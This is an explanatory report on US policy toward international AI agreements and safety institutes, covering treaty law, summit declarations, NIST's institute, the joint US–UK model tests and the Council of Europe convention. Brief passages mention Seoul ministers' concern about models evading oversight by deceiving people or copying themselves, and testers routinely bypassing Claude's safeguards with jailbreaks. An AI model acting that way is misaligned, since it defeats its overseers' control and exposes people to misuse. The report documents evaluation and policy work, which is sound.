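# US government positions on binding international AI rules and AI safety institutes

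## How the United States makes international commitments, and what an AI safety institute does

Since 2023 the United States government has had to decide how far it will accept international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Other governments have presented it with summit declarations, a treaty and plans for United Nations bodies. Several have also set up AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. President Joe Biden's administration founded a US institute in 2023 and supported much of this activity abroad. President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has kept the institute under new names, but his officials reject what they call global governance of AI, meaning any international body or scheme with authority over how states or companies develop it. The US position matters to other countries because American companies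 build many of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Much of the dispute is about legal form. A declaration, an executive agreement and a treaty can contain the same words but give the United States very different duties.

### The forms of a US commitment

In international law, a "treaty" is any agreement between states that they intend to have legal effect (Kirgis, 1997, *International Agreements and U.S. Law*). American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate, and call other binding agreements "executive agreements". *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how each kind is made.

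The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, and the president then sends it to the Senate, where two thirds of the senators present must consent. If all 100 are present, 34 can block it. The Senate may attach conditions to its consent, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, which Congress may pass before or after the negotiation. Both chambers vote, and neither needs a two-thirds majority, although most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Such an agreement binds the United States to its partners just as a treaty does. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took this form.

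A sole executive agreement needs no vote at all, because the president relies on powers that the Constitution gives to the office. The 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War is an example. It too binds the country internationally, but its place in domestic law is weaker: courts have ranked such agreements below a conflicting federal statute where the subject belongs to Congress. (A president can also rest an executive agreement on an earlier treaty that the Senate approved. The United States has no such treaty on AI.)

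A political commitment creates no legal duty, and the executive branch makes such commitments without asking Congress. They can still carry moral and political weight. Mulligan's example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, a non-binding text on borders, human rights and cooperation in Europe that thirty-five states signed.

Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of US international agreements. No court has settled which subjects require a treaty. By custom, arms control usually requires one, and a 1961 law, as amended, generally bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. That law might cover an agreement to restrict military AI systems, but probably not one on testing commercial models.

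A 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of new agreements each month, along with those of non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviewed the non-binding instruments through July 2026 and found that the only legal authority the department cited for any of them was the president's power under Article II of the Constitution to conduct foreign affairs. They included a political understanding on the military use of AI. Instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting, so the public list is incomplete.

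### Signature, ratification, resolutions and declarations

Signature shows that a state intends to join a treaty. Ratification is the later act by which it consents to the obligations, usually by depositing a formal document. In the United States the president ratifies, after the Senate has consented; newspapers often write that the Senate ratifies, which is wrong. Between the two acts a state owes little. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. (The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, though its courts and executive branch generally treat much of it as customary law.)

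Ratification can take decades. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, 40 years after the UN General Assembly adopted it. Some agreements that a president signs never enter into force for the United States. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 but has not yet ratified it.

The UN Charter empowers the General Assembly to make recommendations to member states, but its resolutions are not binding except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. (Security Council decisions can be binding.) A vote for a General Assembly resolution on AI is therefore a political act, however strongly the resolution is worded. The same is true of most summit declarations, because the governments that draft them do not intend to create legal obligations. Whether a document is binding depends on that intention rather than on its title or format, so an exchange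 of letters may be binding even though a document titled "agreement" may not be.

Such texts can lead to law in one indirect way, by contributing to customary international law. A customary rule arises when nearly all states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and resolutions can serve as evidence of that belief. A state that has persistently objected to a customary rule is exempt from it, so governments have some reason to record their objections even to a text without legal force. No rule specific to AI looks close to becoming customary law, and a single declaration would be weak evidence for one.

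### How a later president can leave

Sole executive agreements and political commitments rest on the president's own authority, and legal writers generally agree that a later president can end them alone. Whether a president can do the same with a congressional-executive agreement largely depends on the statute. When Congress authorised membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, for example, it provided for withdrawal on one year's notice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions control within the executive branch, concluded in a 2018 opinion on NAFTA that the president may withdraw alone if the statute has no such restriction. Some scholars disagreed because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, but no court ruled on the point.

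In practice, treaties are hardly more durable than other international commitments, even though they are harder to join. The Constitution has no clause on leaving them. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered dismissal without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Office of Legal Counsel claimed that only the president has the power to withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot limit this power by statute. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, describe the main opposing theory. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving a treaty should take the same approval as joining it, but no court has adopted this theory.

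In climate policy, the Senate unanimously approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, while President Barack Obama joined the 2015 Paris Agreement as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. Trump has withdrawn the United States from both.

- For Paris, the notice in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) has the withdrawal dated 27 January 2025 and effective a year later.
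- For the convention, Trump gave the order on 7 January 2026, in a memorandum in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The notice from the United Nations (2026) has the withdrawal dated 27 February 2026 and effective on 27 February 2027.

The two-thirds rule makes a treaty hard to join but not hard to leave. The one-year wait came from the exit clause in each text, and Senate approval did not lengthen it. That approval may even help a later president rejoin. Nevitt and Patel argue that the 1992 Senate resolution is still valid and would support rejoining without a new vote, though nobody has tested this in court.

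### One sentence in four forms

Suppose the United States and other governments agree on the sentence "developers test frontier models before release". The parties to the agreement are states, but companies do the testing, so a binding version would have to read something like "each party shall ensure that developers in its territory test frontier models before release".

US courts apply some treaty provisions directly as federal law, and lawyers call these self-executing. Other provisions have no effect in court until Congress passes a statute. A court would probably decide that a duty to "ensure" something needs a statute, because the wording implies later legislation. Rewriting the duty as a direct order to developers would not entirely remove that need, since lower courts have held or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money or create criminal liability. Congress would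 have to define a frontier model, decide who runs the tests and set a penalty for skipping them. It passed a similar statute in 1998, which made conduct banned by the Chemical Weapons Convention a federal crime.

| Form | What the United States would owe other states | What Congress would have to enact |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A legal duty to see that US developers test | A testing statute through both chambers, on top of the Senate's two-thirds consent |
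| Congressional-executive agreement | The same legal duty | One statute could approve the agreement and require the tests |
| Sole executive agreement | The same legal duty, if the president promised it | A testing statute, from a Congress that never voted on the promise |
| Political commitment | Nothing in law; perhaps an explanation if testing stopped | Nothing, as long as developers test voluntarily |

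If the agreement entered into force but Congress passed no testing statute, a developer in California could lawfully release an untested model, and the United States would be in breach of its duty to the other parties. This danger is greatest with a sole executive agreement. The State Department's criteria for choosing a form of agreement include whether it affects the nation as a whole, whether it affects state laws and whether it needs new legislation. A testing duty would probably meet all three, which counts against the president acting alone. A president who did so anyway would be safer promising only what the executive branch can deliver, such as a government institute that offers tests to any developer who asks.

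The testing statute would last longest. If a later president withdrew from the treaty, American developers would still have to test until Congress repealed the statute, unless its text tied it to the treaty. Congress could also repeal the statute while the treaty stood, which would free developers from the duty but put the United States in breach of the treaty.

The political commitment would require almost no change from the United States, because it nearly describes existing practice. By May 2026, every major US frontier developer was taking part in voluntary government evaluations before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

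### What an AI safety institute does

The government body that runs those evaluations is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since September 2026. CAISSI's work is fairly typical of what AI safety institutes do.

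The first task of an AI safety institute is to test models. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Testers look for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model is able to do, since a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and attackers try to get around refusals. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. The agreements also cover assessment after release.

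An institute also develops testing methods, because a test result means little unless other people can tell what the test measured and how well. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, published a benchmark named DualChem through a partnership with the US institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Finally, an institute issues guidance, which developers may follow or ignore. NIST lists a set of key practices from the US institute on preparing for and responding to incidents while a model is in training or under evaluation.

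Nearly all of this depends on the companies' consent. An institute can test a model that is already on sale much as any customer can. To test an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, it needs access from the developer, and no US statute obliges developers to provide it. In setting out the centre's tasks in 2025, the Commerce Department referred to "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing and that no bill to provide it had passed. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced a framework, also voluntary, for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics,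 or when companies would begin to use the framework.

A regulator can keep a product off the market. In the United States, for example, a drug company cannot legally sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and the company must supply the evidence. An AI safety institute that finds a dangerous ability in a model can tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer decides what to do. CAISI listed "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of its agreements.

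The voluntary arrangement has some advantages. Companies may show more to a body that cannot punish them, and an institute can change its tests as fast as the models change, without writing a new rule each time. But access depends on the companies' willingness, and it is weakest where testing matters most, with a developer that has something to hide. Without a founding statute, the institute is also vulnerable to whichever administration is in office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 the institute had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

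### The US offices involved

Several offices share responsibility for international AI policy, including two in the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios has headed since 2025, advises the president on science and technology. The National Security Council brings together the president's senior foreign policy, defence and intelligence officials to agree on a common position.

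The State Department conducts diplomacy and is responsible for the legal form of international agreements. Other agencies also negotiate agreements, but they must consult the Secretary of State before signing a binding one and send the department the text within 15 days of concluding it. The department's rules, in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), apply to every agency that negotiates agreements. If the AI institute signed a memorandum with a foreign counterpart, the department would have to decide whether it was binding and whether it was significant enough to report to Congress.

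The US Department of Commerce is responsible for NIST and, through it, for the institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* presents the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The department's 2025 instructions also gave it the diplomatic task of representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same body therefore tests American models for danger and argues abroad against rules that would restrict them. The Treasury, the US finance ministry, has no obvious part in testing models, but AI can come up alongside trade and investment in its economic talks with China and other governments.

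## Summits and the first safety institute, 2023 to January 2025

The United States preferred principles to rules for AI before Biden took office. In May 2019 the first Trump administration joined 41 other governments in adopting the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Under the principles, which create no legal duties, AI should respect human rights, work safely and be open to scrutiny, and the organisations behind it should be accountable for how it works. Biden's officials took much the same approach. Of the main international AI texts that the United States signed or endorsed between 2023 and January 2025, only the Council of Europe's convention is binding.

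### The international part of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the first international AI safety summit opened in England. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It does not commit the United States to anything internationally, and the next president can revoke it. Most of Executive Order 14110 concerned domestic policy, including a requirement that developers training the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Section 11, on relations with other countries, imposed no comparable duty.

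In that section, printed in the Federal Register (2023), Biden told the Secretary of State to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework for managing the risks and harnessing the benefits of AI". Diplomats were to explain US policies to allies and encourage them to support voluntary commitments like those American AI companies had already made. They were also to develop "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations". This is the closest the section comes to rule-making, and read literally, it concerns other countries' rules. Biden did not ask the State Department to negotiate a treaty or propose an international body with authority over AI.

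Other agencies had specific tasks with deadlines. The Commerce Department had 270 days to plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad, on matters such as terminology, the handling of data and risk management. The Department of Homeland Security had the same time to plan how to encourage other countries to adopt its AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's foreign aid agency, had a year to publish a handbook on AI in developing countries and a global research agenda. The diplomatic and standards work excluded military and intelligence matters. (For military AI the United States used a separate political declaration, also from 2023.)

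### Bletchley, the General Assembly and Seoul

Representatives of 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and of the European Union met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. The participants were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said that humans might fail to control such systems. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

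Their promises were modest by comparison. The governments agreed to identify and study shared risks together, while each developed its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They declared that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous abilities. But no government committed to requiring tests. The declaration sets no risk thresholds, creates no body to monitor compliance, and gives no date except 2024 for another meeting. These omissions probably help explain why the United States and China could both accept it.

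The summit's more practical results were separate from the declaration. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed a report on the state of the science, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and its AI Safety Institute, which it called the world's first. The United States also announced its institute at the summit.

The United States drafted the next text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or resolution 78/265, which passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 120 other states backed it, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China among the co-sponsors. Adoption without a vote shows only that no state insisted on one, not that all 193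 members supported the resolution. The US representative argued that the international community must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, called the resolution "just the first step".

*UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), held in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, is mainly about development and moves far from Bletchley's concerns. The General Assembly called on states to help poorer countries with infrastructure, skills and funding so that they too could build and use AI. It encouraged governments, in line with their national priorities, to promote testing before release, ways for users to report faults and incidents, and labels or watermarks on AI-generated content. In the resolution's firmest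 wording, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems "that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The resolution covers only non-military AI and created no new body. It mentions accidents and malicious actors but barely addresses the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced a more detailed agreement among fewer governments. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the summit's three documents. Leaders of ten countries, including the United States, and of the European Union supported creating AI safety institutes. In an annexed statement, they expressed a "shared ambition" to link the institutes in an international network. The network's work "may include" sharing information about the abilities and risks of models, monitoring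 incidents, and exchanging tests and data sets.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further, saying that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds above which the risk would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

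Such thresholds could later have served as a basis for binding rules, since any rule for frontier models must define which models it covers. But the ministers left open who would set the thresholds and what should happen to a model that crossed one. Their plans for frontier models also covered only those on the market or otherwise available to the public. The leaders wrote that they "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by developers. China did not sign any of the three documents.

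### Building the US AI Safety Institute

The government placed the new US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in NIST, part of the Commerce Department, which made Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, responsible for it. The institute started small. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, dates the start of US AISI's operations to early 2024. The more established institutes at that time had about 20 to 30 staff each, most of them technical experts. Annual budgets were mostly around $10 million, though Britain spent about £50 million ($65 million). For fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for US AISI and wider federal work on AI research, standards and testing.

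Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, said its three functions of research, testing and guidance each improved the others. By late 2024 the institute had issued guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models and was about to publish a final report on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, audio, video and text. It also ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that were to contribute to its guidance and testing methods.

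Congress had not passed a law to create the institute or define its tasks. Leading AI companies wanted one. They wrote to Congress in July 2024, and on 21 October a group that included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for legislation before the end of the year. They argued that a statute would "give much needed certainty" to NIST's role while other countries were founding institutes of their own. This support is evidence that the companies found the institute useful, but they also had a commercial reason to prefer a body that tests by consent to a regulator. (CSIS, which took a favourable view of the institute, had funding from Microsoft for its study.)

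The institute had to negotiate its access to models. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release. Kelly told CSIS that she had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with the institute on tests, but the two evaluations of unreleased models it published that year covered only OpenAI and Anthropic models.

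Cooperation abroad also began informally. The American and British governments agreed in an April 2024 memorandum that their two institutes would cooperate closely. The United States also opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, on developing evaluation tools together.

### The joint US–UK tests

In autumn 2024, the US and British institutes worked together to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, each institute ran its own tests during a limited period, and they divided the work into biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

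The testers used four methods. They put questions to the model and usually had another model grade the answers. They gave it tools and a task to complete in a simulated computer environment, where it worked step by step until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientists watched it work on problems in their field. Finally, specialists tried to trick it into answering harmful requests. NIST published these scores for cyber skills, software and reasoning:

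| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

NIST warned that the smaller differences might be within the margin of error, and later models have surpassed all four systems, so the numbers are now only of historical interest. The other two parts of the evaluation are more useful for understanding testing itself.

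In biology, the model scored well below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice questions about research tasks, but its results improved and at times exceeded the experts' when US testers gave it access to bioinformatics software. A model's apparent danger therefore depends partly on the tools testers give it. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

To test the safeguards, the US team used public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They worked in most cases. The British team also used private ones and found that it could "routinely" get around the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that a developer may have further protections against misuse.

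Anthropic received the findings before it released the model. NIST published a summary on 19 November, four weeks after the release, but did not report in it whether Anthropic had changed anything in response.

In December the institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released the model on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The technical report, NIST (2024), covers biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Again each institute ran independent tests, helped the other with methods and interpretation, and gave OpenAI its initial findings before the release.

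NIST called the Claude findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. This is a serious limit because a short test can show that a model has an ability but is much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

### The Network in San Francisco

Raimondo had announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) at Seoul. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, as NIST had announced in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. US AISI was the chair. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul but were not among the first members. Kenya was a first member although it had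 not signed the statement. Some members did not yet have an institute.

In their mission statement, the members described the Network as a forum for technical expertise that would work towards "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The work was meant to fill a gap in the diplomatic texts. CSIS gave the example of a code of conduct in which the G7 told developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks but gave them little guidance on how to do it.

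The United States also had commercial reasons to host the meeting. In NIST's launch fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the departments hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". According to CSIS, US officials could also use the Network to try to influence the EU AI Office's idea of good testing before the office wrote it into rules. The office was the only Network member with regulatory powers, and it had to draw up codes of practice by May 2025 for developers of frontier models, almost all of them American companies.

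The money went to research on synthetic content, such as fake sexual images and voices used for fraud. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million:

- The United States designated $3.8 million through USAID, for safe AI in partner countries generally, with synthetic content as one part of that.
- South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia the equivalent of $1.42 million a year.
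- The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, the AI Safety Fund (a non-profit backed by AI developers and philanthropies) $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000.

These figures total about $11.3 million, counting one year of the Korean and Australian funding. Some of the US share went to other work, so the amount for synthetic content alone was smaller.

The members also issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder (open to input from outside government), iterative and reproducible. These criteria are sensible, but they do not define how much risk is too much, so two governments could meet all six and still disagree about whether a model was safe to release.

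On the same occasion, US AISI announced a US task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute would work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health to test models for dangers in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security. It was building ties with US security agencies while leading a network of foreign governments.

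Before the meeting, the US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first joint testing exercise on Meta's openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B. The purpose was to compare methods, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes used public benchmarks, two of which they knew were too easy for current models, and their experts met weekly in October and November to compare settings and results.

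One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and let it write out its reasoning, and the US and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore first measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, against 94.8 per cent for Britain and 96.4 per cent for the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts and traced the gap to limits on how much text the model could write and to the way each program extracted the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent.

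SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that answers them anyway is making something up. The teams' scores on it differed because of deliberate choices. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The US team let it reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. All three are valid scores for the same model with different amounts of help. For dangerous abilities, the highest score may well be the most relevant, since a determined attacker would also refine the instructions.

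The US team also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The members concluded that they should involve native speakers in future tests.

These were harmless subjects, but the same problem applies to the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. If program settings and instructions alone can produce a gap of six or nine points, governments that agree on a threshold could still disagree about whether a particular model has crossed it, unless they first agree on the test in some detail.

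### Critics and replies

The arrangements had critics from the start, including some supporters of the institutes. Anthropic had volunteered for tests, but other developers could decline. At the San Francisco meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that testing of advanced AI systems should be mandatory, though he added that "we also need to be really careful about how we do it", TIME reported.

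Raimondo and Kelly replied that safety work and innovation support each other, because people adopt a technology sooner if they trust it. CSIS compared the institute to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and rates them from one to five stars. Manufacturers take part willingly because a good rating sells cars, and CSIS hoped that AI developers would compete on safety in the same way. The comparison supports the voluntary model less than it seems to, because the highway agency also sets mandatory safety standards and can order recalls. Its star ratings reward carmakers for exceeding a legal minimum, which did not exist for frontier models.

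CSIS found the Network's mandate vague. The Seoul statement had set no specific goals and no rules on leadership or voting. CSIS also warned that cooperation takes staff time that small institutes can hardly spare. The mission statement and the US chair partly addressed this criticism, but the members still had to discuss governance and how often to meet.

A different objection was that the Network left out China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored the American resolution at the United Nations. On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1, so the Network did not include every country with advanced developers. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, defended the American approach in a recorded message, saying the Chinese Communist Party should not "write the rules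 of the road". CSIS made the more practical argument that a small group can agree faster. It also noted that institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models even with each other.

The argument for a small group is reasonable for joint testing, because a good test for dangerous abilities is sensitive information. It is weaker for shared standards, which would do little to reduce the risk from a Chinese model if China took no part in them. The Biden administration held separate talks with China in 2024, and the UN resolution included everyone, but neither gave Chinese and American testers a common method.

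The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, which the party said hindered innovation. After Trump won the election in November, TIME called the future of US AISI unclear. The companies had asked Congress for a statute to remove this uncertainty, but Congress had not passed one.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The revocation ended Section 11's instructions to US diplomats, and it bore out critics' warnings about relying on one president's order. But the institute survived, later under another name, because the Commerce Department could keep an office in NIST without the order.

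## The Council of Europe treaty the United States signed in 2024

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. The convention's full title also mentions human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Trump left the US signature in place when he revoked Executive Order 14110.

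The United States is not a member of the organisation but took part in the negotiations as an observer. So did ten other states from outside it, including Canada, Israel, Japan and Mexico. China was not among them. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) also counts 68 observers from civil society and industry. (The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is a useful guide to what the drafters meant.)

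### What a party would have to do

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) places duties on states rather than developers. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures. These can be existing laws, and administrative guidance may be enough. According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted states to apply the human rights they already recognise to AI, from a system's design to its retirement, and did not intend to create new rights.

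The treaty's principles cover human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Parties must also try to prevent the use of AI to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions. These obligations are general enough that a government could accept them all without being sure what it would have to change.

The articles on remedies are more specific. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, a party must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to the authorities entitled to see it. Where appropriate, the people affected must also get this information, in enough detail to contest a decision that relied heavily on the system. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. But each party decides for itself which systems could have a significant effect.

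People who deal directly with an AI system should normally know that it is not a human. The drafters give the example of a chatbot on a government website.

Under Article 16, parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures apply throughout an AI system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with those values, and must consider whether to ban or suspend them.

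Each party needs at least one body with enough independence, expertise and power to oversee compliance. It can be an existing body, even one inside the government, as long as it is sufficiently independent of the people it supervises. The United States could perhaps use the inspectors general who already audit its federal agencies.

Representatives of the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss problems, exchange information and recommend how to interpret the treaty. The conference has no fixed timetable. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has dealt with public bodies and private companies. Parties from outside the Council of Europe, as the United States would be, must help pay for the conference.

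### The exceptions

Three exceptions narrow these duties:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a company carries them out. Other international law still applies to them. Ordinary police work stays within the treaty, as does the civilian use of a system that also has security uses.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the treaty altogether. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's own founding statute.
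- **Research and development.** The treaty does not apply to work on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The third exception matters most for AI safety because it leaves a frontier model mostly outside the treaty until release. Once the model is available, the drafters expect it to comply in principle, including in how the developer designed and built it. The text does not make clear whether a powerful model that a company uses only internally counts as "available for use".

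### No court, no penalties and nothing specific on frontier models

The treaty has no fines or other sanctions for a party that breaks its promises. If two parties disagree, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The conference can help them reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Its recommendations are not binding, though the parties should consider them in good faith.

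Under the treaty, a person harmed by an AI system can complain only to national authorities. In Council of Europe member states, the same person might be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but that court has no authority over the United States.

The treaty also contains no specific duty on frontier models. It has no threshold for computing power or dangerous abilities, and it does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. The clause on testing before first use comes closest to the earlier example, "developers test frontier models before release". However, each party decides when testing is appropriate, and the tests concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, so a government could reasonably include tests for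 that ability, although another government could read the same clause and leave them out.

### The dispute over private companies

Companies develop most frontier models, so the hardest question in the negotiations was whether the treaty should cover companies. The United States, supported by some other non-EU governments, wanted the duties to apply to public bodies, with each country free to decide whether to extend them to companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted companies included, as they were in the EU's own AI Act, and civil society groups campaigned for the same duties to apply to public bodies and companies. The United States had a practical reason for its position, since it has no general AI statute and a treaty that fully covered companies would probably have required one.

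Article 3 is a compromise. A party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's main duties, in Chapters II to VI, to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

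According to the explanatory report, the second option still obliges a party to address risks from private actors, but the party may do so without new legislation, for instance through administrative or voluntary measures. The United States could therefore try to rely on its developers' voluntary testing agreements, though these would not cover discrimination or privacy. The drafters said they expected the approaches of states that chose this option "to develop over time", but set no deadline.

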